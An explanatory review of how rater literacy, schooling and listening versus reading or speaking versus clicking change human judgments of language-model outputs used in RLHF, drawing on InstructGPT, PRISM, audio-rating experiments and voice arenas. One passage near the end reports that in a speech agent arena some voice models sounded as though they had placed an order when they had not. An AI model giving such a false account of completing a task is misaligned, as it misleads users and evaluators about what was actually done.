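# How Rater Literacy and Spoken or Written Formats Change Human Judgments of AI Outputs

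## Where reading and speech enter a rating

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained partly on human opinion. Developers show people, called raters, several answers to the same request and ask which is best, or whether any is offensive or dangerous. Developers use the raters' choices and scores (preference judgments) and verdicts on safety (harm judgments) to train new models and to help compare finished ones.

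Most raters read the answers on a screen and reply with a mouse or keyboard. But companies now also deploy models that talk, and hundreds of millions of adults cannot read. Few experiments have tested whether judgments of model outputs depend on the rater's literacy or education, or on whether the rater reads or listens, clicks or speaks. Much of the other evidence comes from older research on survey respondents and consumers, who were doing different tasks.

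### One rating, start to finish

Suppose someone asks a model how long cooked rice keeps. The model produces two answers, a short one and a longer one with a warning about bacteria. A rater reads or hears both, is asked "Which answer is better?" and picks the longer one. The software then stores the prompt, both answers and the rater's preference as a label. Language is either written or spoken at four points in this process.

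| Point | Written | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt (the request to the model) | Someone types it | Someone says it |
| Answer (output modality) | The rater reads it | The rater hears it, often through text-to-speech software, which reads written text aloud |
| Rating question, with its instructions | The rater reads it | A recording or an interviewer reads it out |
| Reply (rating modality) | The rater clicks, taps, drags a slider or types | The rater says it |

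Each of the four points can be written or spoken, which makes sixteen combinations. The best-known rating projects all use the same one, in which everything is written. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how raters judged answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT. They read prompts that mostly came from customers, scored each answer from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content or gave harmful advice. They then ranked between four and nine answers.

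The hardest reading in that job may well have been the rating question. OpenAI's written instructions for the final evaluations defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" at length and told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. But the more helpful answer should win if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about something high-stakes such as medical or legal advice. Someone who could easily understand both answers about rice might still struggle to follow that rule.

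Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked raters a much simpler question in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The dataset holds 8,011 live conversations between people and 21 models, drawn from a pool of 1,500 participants. Participants typed their own prompts, which averaged 13 words, and up to four models replied. Participants rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but hid it, so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. The model with the top score then continued the conversation, giving two new answers to rate at each turn. Participants received no guidelines on what makes an answer good. The researchers instructed the models to stay under 50 words, partly to keep length from swaying the ratings, but the answers averaged 89 words.

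PRISM raters also judged answers to their own questions, whereas OpenAI's raters had to infer what a customer had wanted.

Studies can also mix speech and text. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) turned PRISM conversations into audio. In the main experiment, listeners heard the answers but still read the conversation so far and gave their ratings with a slider. The "audio ratings" therefore involved speech at only one of the four points. Anyone comparing speech with text needs to check which points changed, because a difference that appears when the answer is spoken may not appear when the rater's reply is spoken.

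### From labels to a reward model

Raters cannot judge every answer a model produces during training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore usually uses a second model, the reward model, which learns from the stored labels to predict what raters would prefer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward.

The link between rewards and labels is normally the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

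P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. If A has a reward of 1.5 and B has a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference.

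Training runs this in reverse. For each label, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The software then adjusts the reward model to reduce the penalty. If 73 of every 100 raters choose A, the gap that minimizes the average penalty is about 1. If only 60 do, it is about 0.4. So a change in the raters, or in how they receive the answers, that moves 13 people in a hundred will more than halve the gap, and the labels don't record why the raters chose as they did.

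OpenAI's interface encouraged raters to call a tie when two answers seemed about equally good, but OpenAI did not train on ties. Raters differ in how far apart two scores must be before they name a winner. Those who often call ties therefore contribute fewer training labels per hour than those who always choose, so their preferences influence the training less.

Developers accept the loss of detail because comparing outputs is easier than scoring them. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, spanning several tasks, in which people agreed more about which of two outputs was better than about where each belonged on an absolute scale. Only 30 of the roughly 500 papers in the review applied preference learning to audio, and those 30 include work on music and on recognizing emotion in voices.

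Once the reward model is ready, the main model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm then adjusts the main model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. For InstructGPT, this last stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model carried over any habits the raters had to questions they never saw.

### Measuring agreement

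A label is worth learning from only if other raters would tend to give the same one. OpenAI's training raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but two raters choosing at random would agree on half of all pairs.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. It is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. With 27 disagreements in 100 pairs, no ties, and each side winning half the time, chance alone would produce 50 disagreements, so alpha is 1 − 27/50, or 0.46. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and a negative value means that raters disagree more than expected by chance. Alpha also works for slider scores, where a small difference between scores counts as less disagreement than a large one.

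The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in slider scores that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from some raters being more generous or from unexplained noise. For the participants who read their answers, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly report an ICC of 0.24 for a single rater, so about three quarters of the variation in one person's scores came from the rater or from noise. Averaging over nine raters cancels much of that. The usual formula for k raters is k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC), which here gives (9 × 0.24) / (1 + 8 × 0.24), or 0.74, in line with the figure the researchers report for the average. Alpha on the same slider scores was 0.23, close to the single-rater ICC as expected, because both describe individual ratings.

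When a study compares readers with listeners and has only one or two raters per answer, a difference between the groups could easily be noise. A high ICC within each group also doesn't guarantee that the groups agree with each other, because nine readers can consistently prefer one of two answers while nine listeners consistently prefer the other.

### Reading, schooling and digital skill

Literacy is the ability to read and understand written text. Research on raters often doesn't measure it directly and relies instead on years of schooling or on the rater having completed an online form. Completing the form is closer to a test of digital literacy, which is skill with phones, apps and computers. Literacy, schooling and digital literacy are only loosely correlated.

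The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) tests adults directly. Its literacy scale runs from below Level 1 to Level 5, and people below Level 2 cannot reliably find and understand information in a long text with some distractions. According to the OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults*, 61% of adults who did not finish upper secondary school score below Level 2, compared with 30% of those who finished it but went no further and 13% of those with a tertiary qualification.

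The survey has a separate test of adaptive problem solving. Scores on it partly reflect digital literacy and correlate only moderately with literacy scores. About 31% of adults score at Level 1 or below on this test and struggle with basic digital interfaces or routine problems.

The number of people counted as unable to read depends heavily on how literacy is defined. UNESCO sets a low standard, requiring only that a person can read and write, with understanding, a short and simple sentence about their everyday life. UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* reports that 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy by that definition in 2024, two thirds of them women. UNDP's *The words that change lives* still gave this figure in September 2026.

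Adult literacy rates are rough. Montoya's *SDG 4.6.2*, a presentation from UNESCO's statistics institute, reports that 112 countries, a little over half, have adult literacy data for 2015–2024, some of it self-reported. Our World in Data's *How is literacy measured?* explains that people are often simply asked "can you read and write?", and that the head of the household sometimes answers for everyone. It adds that some countries have defined literacy by schooling, such as Greece, which required six years of primary school, and Paraguay, which required two.

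The OECD's threshold for low literacy is higher than UNESCO's. In the latest survey round, an average of 26% of adults aged 16 to 65 scored at Level 1 or below in literacy, from 10% in Japan to 53% in Chile, according to the OECD's *Literacy skills*. The headline average in the OECD's July 2026 report, *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, is 31% because it counts adults with low literacy or low numeracy. Adults at Level 1 or below in literacy typically struggle to find a single stated fact in a short text or fill in a basic form. UNESCO's 739 million would not include most of them. They could probably read a two-line answer from a chatbot, but comparing two long answers under OpenAI's rule about exceptions is much harder.

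Some people with low literacy scores read well in another language. The latest survey round includes people who could not take the full assessment because of language barriers and estimates their scores from their background. Nearly a third of this small group had a post-secondary qualification. The same problem arises in English-language ratings whenever English is not the rater's own language.

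### Who has rated models

The people behind the early rating datasets were far more educated than the public. Kirk and colleagues put the education figures of five earlier projects beside their own:

| Raters | People who gave their education | Without a university degree |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries (2020) | 21 | 14.3% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | 19 | 10.5% |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless assistant (2022) | 28 | 17.9% |
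| Anthropic, attempts to provoke harmful answers (2022) | 115 | 34.8% |
| DeepMind, Sparrow chatbot (2022) | 533 | 0% |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 40.8% |

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) records that Sparrow's raters had to be native English speakers in the UK with at least an undergraduate qualification. OpenAI hired about 40 raters for InstructGPT, and 19 of them answered a voluntary survey. Of those 19, ten had an undergraduate degree, seven had a master's and two had stopped at high school.

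OpenAI also screened its training raters for agreement with its own researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% on rankings and on flagging sensitive text, so candidates who judged differently, for whatever reason, were less likely to be hired. As a check, the company hired a second group without the screening. These raters agreed with each other 77% of the time, slightly more often than the screened raters did. That result eases concern about the screening, but less so about literacy, because both groups came through the same two contractors.

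PRISM's pool was much broader, but only 43 of its 1,500 participants had left school without completing secondary education. Kirk and colleagues recruited all the participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They matched their British and American samples to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education. Participants needed English and a laptop or desktop computer, since the task did not work on mobile devices. The researchers acknowledge that their participants "must be digital natives". The task excluded fluent readers who owned only a phone, as well as people who could not read. Some rating projects in India collect speech by phone instead.

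PRISM's education table can't be used to estimate its participants' literacy. Applying the OECD's averages for each level of schooling would put about a fifth of them below Level 2 in literacy. That is probably much too high for people who wrote several sentences about their values, typed every prompt and added about 29 words of feedback after each conversation. The task selected for reading and writing ability, which questions about schooling don't measure.

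Recent studies also rely on participants from Prolific. *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on tailoring models to individual users, builds on the original PRISM participants and their ratings. The 106 people in the audio experiment by Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly were Prolific users in the United States, so these listeners also had to read to join the study.

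## Hearing a model's answer instead of reading it

At least two experiments have had people judge the same model-written answers by listening and by reading. In the more detailed one, Broukhim and colleagues turned PRISM conversations into audio. Their main finding was that listeners and readers agreed on the better answer only about half the time. That result is weaker than it sounds, but the same data contain better evidence that hearing an answer changes how much people like it.

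### The same answers, read and heard

The researchers picked 100 exchanges from PRISM conversations that had no assigned theme. In each exchange, two models had answered the same prompt. To vary length, they took a quarter of the exchanges from the 10% with the largest differences in length, where one answer was at least 449 characters longer than the other. A text-to-speech program called Kokoro read all 200 answers aloud in one female voice. The researchers replaced clips with mispronunciations and left out offensive or distressing content.

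Each of the 106 participants was randomly assigned to read or listen, and judged 20 pairs of answers. Everyone read the conversation so far, then read or heard the two answers one after the other, scored each on a slider like PRISM's, and chose a winner or a tie. Listeners had to play each clip to the end the first time but could replay it afterwards, and they also rated sound quality on a second slider. Excluding people who preferred a nonsensical answer in an attention check left 48 readers and 46 listeners, or about nine scores per answer from each group.

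| | Readers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| ICC for a single rater | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| ICC for the average of about nine raters | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Median gap between the two scores when a rater named a winner | 34 points | 20 points |
| Extra points for an answer one standard deviation longer | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Time per pair | 79 seconds | 136 seconds |
| Difficulty, as rated by participants on a 5-point scale | 2.45 | 2.50 |

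Listeners were at least as consistent with each other as readers were. They took 47 minutes to finish a session that took readers 27, but they did not find it harder, and neither group's scores drifted during the session.

When listeners named a winner, they had usually scored the two answers closer together than readers had. Broukhim and colleagues call this a narrower decision threshold. But they measured the gap between scores after raters had chosen, and that gap could also shrink because two answers sound more alike than they look. If that were the reason, listeners should have called more ties, but on a subset of 30 prompts they called a tie 34% of the time and readers 36%. Listeners also weren't just using a smaller part of the slider, because readers still left larger gaps (about 1.4 against 1.1) when the researchers divided each gap by the spread of that rater's own scores. A developer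 who turns slider scores into labels with one fixed cutoff would therefore discard more of the listeners' choices as ties.

The evidence that listeners have less length bias is weaker. Both readers and listeners scored longer answers higher, and the effect was smaller among listeners. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups, 0.03 to 3.02 points, barely excludes zero.

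Both groups also scored the second answer about 2.6 points higher than the first. The experiment found no sign that this recency effect was stronger for listeners (p = 0.73), although survey researchers know it from questions that interviewers read aloud. Presenting answers one at a time may matter more than presenting them as speech, since readers in this experiment also saw them one at a time, whereas rating software often shows written answers side by side. The researchers varied which answer came first, which cancels the effect in a group's average but still adds noise to individual choices.

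### Did listeners pick different winners?

The researchers averaged each group's scores for every answer and counted the answer with the higher average in each pair as the winner. Readers and listeners had the same winner for 53 of the 100 prompts, compared with about 50 expected by chance.

The 53% agreement between preferences for written and spoken answers doesn't by itself show that written preferences are useless for predicting spoken ones. Two separate panels of nine readers would also disagree on some prompts, because an average of nine scores is still noisy and many pairs of answers are about equally good. The 53% is notable only if two such panels would agree much more often, and Broukhim and colleagues don't report that rate for the full 100 prompts.

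The reliability figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose the gaps between the two answers' average scores follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and that the gaps from two panels have a correlation of ρ. Then

P(same winner) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Two panels of readers would agree on 77% of prompts if ρ equals the readers' ICC of 0.74. That estimate is probably too high, because part of the ICC comes from differences between prompts, some of which got two good answers and others two poor ones. Those differences raise the ICC but don't help anyone choose between the two answers to a prompt.

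The paper's closest check suggests a much lower ceiling. On a subset of 30 prompts, the researchers split each group into random halves and compared the halves' winners. The halves agreed on 54% of prompts in the reading group and 56% in the listening group. Each half had only four or five raters per answer, and the ratings were noisier on this subset than on the full set. By the formula above, 54% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13. Doubling the number of raters would raise the correlation to about 0.22 and the agreement to about 57%.

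With only 100 prompts, a result of 53% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 63%. Hearing the answers changed many winners if two panels of readers would agree 77% of the time, but the result is no evidence that it changed any if they would agree only 57% of the time.

The better evidence comes from a mixed model, a type of regression that separates differences between prompts, differences between raters and leftover noise. Its outcome is the gap between the two scores a rater gave in one trial. The researchers first estimated a single shift in that gap, across all prompts, when people listened instead of reading. The estimate was 1.7 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. This is unsurprising because the choice of which answer in each pair counts as the first is largely arbitrary.

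They then let the shift vary by prompt, which made the model fit the data much better (χ² = 22.1 with 2 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). The shifts had a standard deviation of 12.9 points. If they are normally distributed, hearing the answers moved the gap by more than 13 points in either direction on about a third of prompts. The median gap when a listener named a winner was only 20 points.

Counting winners treats a one-point lead the same as a forty-point lead, while the mixed model uses the size of every gap. The model also estimates how much raters in the same group disagree, which should keep ordinary noise from being counted as an effect of listening. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Based on the scatter of scores on one subset of 30 prompts, chance alone would make the two groups' average gaps differ by about 9 points on a typical prompt, but the median difference across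 all 100 prompts was 13.

It's less clear whether the words or the recordings caused these shifts. Listeners who rated a clip one standard deviation higher for sound also rated the answer 7.8 points higher for content. If Kokoro read one answer in a pair less smoothly than the other, that alone could change the winner. Broukhim and colleagues repeated their analyses of length and order with sound quality included and got much the same results. But that check used only the listeners' scores, so it could not test the shifts between reading and listening.

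The winner changed for 68% of prompts that depended on earlier turns in the conversation and 35% of other prompts. Noise alone would push the rate towards 50% but not beyond it. The percentages are consistent with 25 changes in 37 prompts and 22 in 63, and coin tosses would produce at least 25 changes in 37 about one time in forty. This hints at real reversals, though it is only one of several ways to divide the prompts. Prompt type, such as factual questions, requests for advice and creative writing, did not significantly predict how much hearing mattered.

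The three prompts with the largest disagreements suggest what might be going on:

- Someone asked for "an interesting fact about fishes". Readers preferred an answer with three facts, by 82 points to 48. Listeners preferred an answer with one fact, by 91 to 58, and one complained that the other answer "went off course".
- Someone asked for a six-month professional wrestling storyline. One answer told a richer story but crowned the champion after three months and then broke off. Readers marked it down and preferred the other answer by 73 to 45. Listeners preferred the richer story by 90 to 73.
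- Someone wanted something lighter to watch. One answer gave a reasonable recommendation and then carried on with an invented piece of dialogue. Readers scored it about the same as its rival (68 against 66), while listeners gave it 34 against 75.

The researchers chose these examples because they were the most extreme of the 100, so chance has probably exaggerated the differences.

### Changing the voice and the conversation

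In the main experiment, listeners heard the answers in a single synthetic voice and read the conversation that came before them. Both choices limit what the results can show about listening, so Broukhim and colleagues ran two follow-up experiments with new listeners, each on 30 of the prompts. The first changed the voice. In the second, listeners heard the earlier conversation as well as the answers, either in one voice throughout or in separate voices for the user and the assistant.

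| What raters read or heard | Average gap when naming a winner | Extra points per standard deviation of length |
|---|---|---|
| **First set of 30 prompts** | | |
| Written answers | 41.4 | 5.3 |
| Original voice | 29.3 | 4.7 |
| Male voice, same software | 28.1 | 1.8 |
| Higher female voice, other software | 26.1 | 3.0 |
| Fast, expressive voice, other software | 36.7 | 6.7 |
| **Second set of 30 prompts** | | |
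| Written conversation, written answers | 31.9 | 4.6 |
| Written conversation, spoken answers | 19.0 | 3.2 |
| All spoken, one voice | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| All spoken, two voices | 29.1 | 1.3 |

The narrower gap appeared again with two of the three new voices. The third voice, from a program called Chatterbox, spoke at about 200 words a minute, compared with 158 for the original voice, and its pitch varied nearly twice as much. The gap among its listeners was closer to the gap among readers, but only 16 people heard this voice, too few to tell whether its effect differed from that of the original.

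The two-voice conversation is a bigger problem for the main result. It is the closest of these set-ups to how people use a voice assistant, and its listeners' gaps were almost as large as readers'. These listeners did not differ significantly from readers in a direct test (p = 0.62), and their difference from the original listeners just missed significance (p = 0.053). Perhaps the narrow gaps in the main experiment came partly from the oddness of reading a conversation and then hearing its end.

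The one-voice version produced the smallest gaps, but 10 of its 22 listeners gave everything nearly the same score. The gap among listeners who took more time was 19.6, about the same as in the original audio condition.

The length figures vary too much to show whether listening weakens length bias. Chatterbox's listeners favored longer answers more than readers did, but listeners who heard the whole conversation hardly favored them. None of these groups had more than 23 people.

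An earlier version of the paper reported that listeners' scores came closest to those the original PRISM participants gave during their own conversations, and suggested that audio ratings might be a better guide to what users think. The current version reverses this finding, with readers' scores closely matching the original scores and listeners' scores running higher.

Broukhim and colleagues also asked three language models to score the answers, as text and as audio. The models' scores correlated with the listeners' averages at 0.70 to 0.72 and with the readers' averages at 0.48 to 0.69. For the spoken answers, the models' scores were off by 12 to 14 points on average. An LLM judge with errors of that size could often pick the wrong winner, because the median winning margin among listeners was 20 points.

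Native English speakers made up 88% of the raters. By chance, 60% of the readers but only 44% of the listeners had a university degree. Adjusting for education did not change the effects of listening, though everyone in the sample could read.

### Answers that are too long to listen to

The earlier experiment, in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024), asked people directly what was wrong with spoken answers. It used requests from Dolly-15K, a collection written by people, that someone might plausibly put to a voice assistant, such as "How do I start running?" GPT-4 answered 80 of them, and Amazon's text-to-speech software read the answers out. Three raters scored each answer from 0 to 2 on six qualities. Every rater did a reading task and a listening task, in random order, and heard the request as well as the answer when listening.

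Listeners gave lower scores than readers for length (1.44 against 1.70), amount of information (1.59 against 1.72) and ease of understanding (1.77 against 1.84). All three differences were statistically significant. When listeners marked an answer down for length, they thought it was too long 90% of the time. When they marked one down for amount of information, they thought it gave too much 87.5% of the time.

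Scores for helpfulness, relevance and correctness did not differ significantly, but GPT-4 was answering easy questions well, and all of these averages were at least 1.95 out of 2, which left almost no room for a difference to appear. Cho and colleagues take the result to mean that people judge these qualities much the same way whether they hear or read an answer. The experiment could not have detected errors that listeners might miss and readers catch on harder questions or in worse answers.

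Cho's listeners complained that answers were too long, while Broukhim's gave longer answers higher scores. The length of the answers may explain the difference. PRISM's averaged only 89 words, while a newer version of GPT-4, used in a later part of the Cho study, averaged 182 when nobody asked it to be brief. Listeners may welcome more detail up to some point and resent it after that. The studies also asked listeners different questions, and a person can think an answer is too long but still prefer it to a shorter one that leaves something out.

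Cho and colleagues then collected SpeechPref, a dataset of more than 20,000 pairs of answers compared by ear. To get a wide range of styles, they combined three models with four sets of instructions and three randomness settings, and added the answers from the original dataset. Raters heard the request and both answers in full before choosing, without ever seeing the text, and briefly explained each choice. The 71 people who did the study's rating tasks came from countries where English is the main language. Before starting, they had to agree well enough with the researchers on a trial batch, much as OpenAI had required of its raters.

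The team used SpeechPref to train two small open models, OLMo and Falcon. They mostly used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones without a separate reward model. They also tried giving the models written instructions, based on advice from radio producers, to use simple sentences, avoid lists and brackets, and offer the first few steps of a long procedure before asking whether to go on.

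| Average words per answer | OLMo | Falcon |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 211 | 45 |
| Trained on SpeechPref | 175 | 41 |
| Given instructions and examples | 109 | 48 |
| Both | 96 | 51 |

For OLMo, instructions and examples shortened the answers far more than training did, and combining them with training shortened the answers most. Falcon's answers were short to begin with, and the combined version made them slightly longer. Listeners still preferred it to the original, so brevity alone doesn't explain their preferences. When they preferred the combined version to the one with only instructions and examples, common reasons were that it asked better follow-up questions (37% of cases) or sounded more conversational (28%).

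Listeners preferred the combined versions to the original models, or called a tie, in about three quarters of comparisons. Adding SpeechPref training to the instructions and examples gave OLMo a lead of 19 percentage points over the version with only the instructions and examples, and gave Falcon a lead of 10. Each comparison covered only 60 pairs of answers, so the smaller lead could easily be due to chance.

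Radio-style instructions alone worked very well for GPT-4 and shortened its answers from 182 words to 37. But even with examples added, 13.6% of its answers contained lists or other material that can't be spoken, compared with 1.2% for the trained Falcon. Training may therefore make a model follow the rules of speech more reliably.

These results show that preferences collected from listeners can improve spoken answers, but not that preferences collected from readers would have done worse, because nobody read and judged the same 20,000 pairs. A model trained on readers' choices between short, plain answers and long, formatted ones might have improved as well.

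### Why hearing might change a judgment

The simplest explanation is that listeners can't skim. They have to sit through a stray piece of dialogue at the end of an answer, which a reader can ignore. The film recommendation above fits this explanation. So does the fact that readers sped up by about 16% for each standard deviation of progress through the session, while listeners sped up by about 9%.

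*Speech vs. Transcript* (Sharma, Shon and colleagues, 2024) offers related evidence, though its participants wrote summaries rather than judging model outputs. Professional annotators summarized 1,002 radio interview clips of up to two minutes, some from the recording and some from a transcript. Listeners' summaries averaged 57 words, compared with 79 for readers' summaries, and mentioned fewer names and other specific items. Summaries by different listeners also resembled each other more than summaries by different readers did. Listeners seem to have kept the main points and left out details.

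Automatic and human evaluations differed on whether that made the summaries better. The listeners' summaries scored slightly higher on an automatic metric of factual consistency (84.6 against 82.7). But when 15 people compared summaries of 30 clips, they more often chose the transcript-based summary over the recording-based one as more factual (40% against 23%) and as the better representation of the interview (49% against 21%). These judges could see the transcript, which may have favoured summaries full of checkable detail. The study raises the possibility that people rating a model's answer reward its gist when they hear it and its specifics when they read it.

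Memory is another possible explanation. In *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, Munz describes a waiter reciting the day's specials. By the end, the diner has trouble recalling the first dish, whereas a printed menu lets them look back and compare. Munz is writing about consumer choice, but a rater who hears two long answers is in a similar position. Cho and colleagues found lower scores for ease of understanding, which fits this explanation. The experiment by Broukhim and colleagues supports it less. If listeners were forgetting the first answer, they should have favoured the second more strongly than readers did, but they didn't. They replayed the first clip after hearing the second in 23% of trials, which may have made up for any forgetting. Raters who can't replay a clip, or who have to pay for the data, might not compensate in this way.

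Finally, a voice suggests a person. In a consumer-choice study presented as a conference poster (Mariadassou, 2019), 778 people chose between two word games after receiving a recommendation. They followed spoken recommendations more often than handwritten ones, even when the voice was automated. Voice may affect ratings in a similar way. When Broukhim and colleagues analysed 658 written explanations, listeners more often used the words "user" and "help", while readers more often used "detail", "response" and "give". The researchers suggest that listeners were judging whether the answer helped the user, while readers were examining its content.

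That may be right, but it doesn't explain the narrower gaps between scores. If a sense of talking to someone had narrowed the gaps, the most expressive voice and the two-voice conversation should have narrowed them further. Instead, both produced wider gaps than the original audio did, closer to those among readers.

### Voting on spoken answers

Voice arenas, where people compare two anonymous models and vote, now provide much larger collections of judgments on spoken outputs. They have no matching group of readers, so they can't isolate the effect of hearing. But they show what people prefer when they listen to models that generate speech themselves, rather than to a program reading text aloud.

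Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built the S2S-Arena benchmark for speech models because existing tests relied heavily on evaluating text and largely ignored emotion, intonation and other features of the voice. LLMs cannot yet safely replace human listeners as judges. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests spoken dialogue over several turns with pairwise votes and detailed scoring, found significant discrepancies between human and LLM judges.

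*Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena on a chat platform run by the data company Scale. People speak to a model for their own purposes, in more than 60 languages, and occasionally receive answers from two models to compare. They speak their prompts in both versions of the arena, but hear the answers in one and read them in the other.

Voters preferred longer, more detailed answers in both the written and spoken versions. This fits Broukhim and colleagues' conclusion that listening doesn't eliminate length bias, although the listeners here could also see a transcript beside the audio. Formatting such as headings and bullet points strongly influenced people who read the answers (a coefficient of 0.31) but had much less influence on people who heard them (0.07). The transcript may well account for that remaining influence, since formatting can't be heard.

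The answer that played first had a small advantage, about one percentage point between equally good models, which is the opposite of the order effect in the PRISM experiment. This may be because voters only had to hear three seconds of each answer. Someone satisfied with the first could vote without hearing much of the second, whereas Broukhim's listeners had to hear both in full.

Some models also did better in one version of the arena than in the other. Among readers, OpenAI's GPT Realtime scored 125 points below Qwen 3 Omni on Elo, a rating computed from wins and losses, but among listeners it was only 38 points behind. However, a speech model may use different words when it speaks, and Qwen's losses among listeners came mainly from how it sounded. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of hearing an answer with differences in the answers themselves.

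Pleasant speech can also hide a model's failure to complete a task. *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, describes paid participants who held live voice conversations with two anonymous models and chose the one they preferred. Some conversations involved a task, such as ordering takeout, and the company checked whether the model completed it. A version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live ranked first in preference but completed only 74.6% of its tasks, while Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 had the highest completion rate, at 94.7%.

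The gap is too large to be noise, since the *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis gives a 95% confidence interval of 69.4% to 79.2% for Gemini's completion rate. Participants tended to prefer models that replied quickly and sounded natural, and in some conversations the model sounded as though it had placed the order when it hadn't. A written chat could mislead people in the same way, but the arena includes no written chats, so it can't show whether the voice made people easier to fool.

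## Speaking a prompt or a rating instead of writing it

In the experiments by Broukhim and colleagues, listeners heard the models' answers but scored them with a slider. Someone who rates by phone, or who can't read a screen, may have to say aloud which answer is better. Most of the evidence on the effects of speaking a response comes from consumer research, in which people described restaurants, picked snacks or ordered from chatbots. The participants in that research didn't judge a model's answers for training or evaluation, and some of the inferences from their behavior to ratings are weak.

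### How speaking changes an opinion

Berger, Rocklage and Packard, in *Expression Modalities*, compared spoken and written opinions in six studies. They measured emotion with the Evaluative Lexicon, a list of 1,541 words that more than 600 people had rated from 0 to 9 for how much emotion each implies. "Enjoyable" scores 6.58 and "impeccable" scores 4.27, although they are about equally positive. Berger and colleagues scored each opinion by its most emotional word and adjusted for how extreme the wording was.

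| What people described | Sample | Spoken | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics, in YouTube and Amazon reviews | 220 reviews | 6.41 | 5.90 |
| A restaurant they liked or disliked | 172 people | 5.50 | 5.06 |
| Restaurants they liked | 60 people | 6.52 | 5.89 |
| Restaurants they liked | 204 people, with the row below | 6.43 | 5.97 |
| The same, after an instruction to think first | | 6.04 | 6.10 |
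| Any experiences they liked | 256 people, with the row below | 6.62 | 6.25 |
| The same, after an instruction to deliberate first | | 6.34 | 6.37 |

The comparison of reviews matched products but not reviewers, and YouTube reviewers may differ from Amazon reviewers in ways besides speaking instead of writing. The other studies were randomized experiments. Speakers who were not told to pause scored 0.37 to 0.63 points higher than writers, or between a sixth and a quarter of the distance from "impeccable" to "enjoyable".

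The effect is real but modest. Among the 172 people, speaking or writing accounted for about 3% of the variation in emotion after other factors were set aside, and the effect was the same for praise and complaints. Adjusting for the number of words raised the p-value from 0.029 to 0.082, so this experiment alone is not strong evidence. Another 201 people read the opinions from the 60-person study and also found the written ones less emotional, rating them 4.10 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.43 for the spoken ones.

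Berger and colleagues think people express calmer opinions in writing because writing gives them time to deliberate. Their first test of this, a 60-person study, gave weak evidence. People said they had deliberated slightly more when writing than when speaking (3.88 against 3.48 out of 7, p = 0.08). An analysis of whether deliberation explained the calmer words supported the idea only with an 84% confidence interval, not the usual 95%.

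The instruction to pause gives better evidence. It made speakers sound like writers and had no effect on writers, as one would expect if writers were already deliberating. The drop among speakers only just reached significance in each of the two experiments (p = 0.050 and 0.048), but the pattern was the same in both. In the larger experiment, Berger and colleagues also asked about six other possible explanations, including formality, audience size and whether the words leave a permanent record, and none of them explained the difference.

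More emotional wording isn't necessarily more favourable, and because the researchers adjusted for extremity, their results can't show whether speaking would raise or lower a score. Emotional wording could still mislead whoever interprets a spoken comment. In the last study, 301 people read restaurant opinions from the earlier experiment, and when the wording was more emotional, they thought the person liked the restaurant more and were keener to try it themselves. If a platform asks raters to talk about an answer and then has someone turn the comment into a score, that person might likewise mistake the more emotional "amazing" for higher praise than "excellent". The error would probably be small, because multiplying the difference in emotion between speaking and writing (0.63) by the effect of emotion on readers' interest (0.09 per point) gives about 0.06 on a seven-point scale.

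### How speaking changes a choice

Tilburg University's *Ordering food by iPad leads to healthier choice* (2016) describes six studies by Anne-Kathrin Klesse, Jonathan Levav and Caroline Goukens in which people chose between tempting, high-calorie food and something healthier. Some said their choice, while others wrote it, pressed a button or took the item. Those who spoke picked the tempting food more often. In one experiment, students could have a Twix or a banana. According to Fox News, 62% of those who spoke chose the Twix, compared with 43% of those who wrote and 35% of those who pressed a button.

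The effect disappeared when people spoke a foreign language. In *How decision expression alters decisions*, Adams reports Levav's explanation that speaking a foreign language takes concentration and so engages the part of the brain needed for self-control. The team drew this idea from earlier brain research. The explanation fits Berger's finding that speakers who stop to think sound like writers. If it is right, raters working in a second language may choose the same way whether they speak or click.

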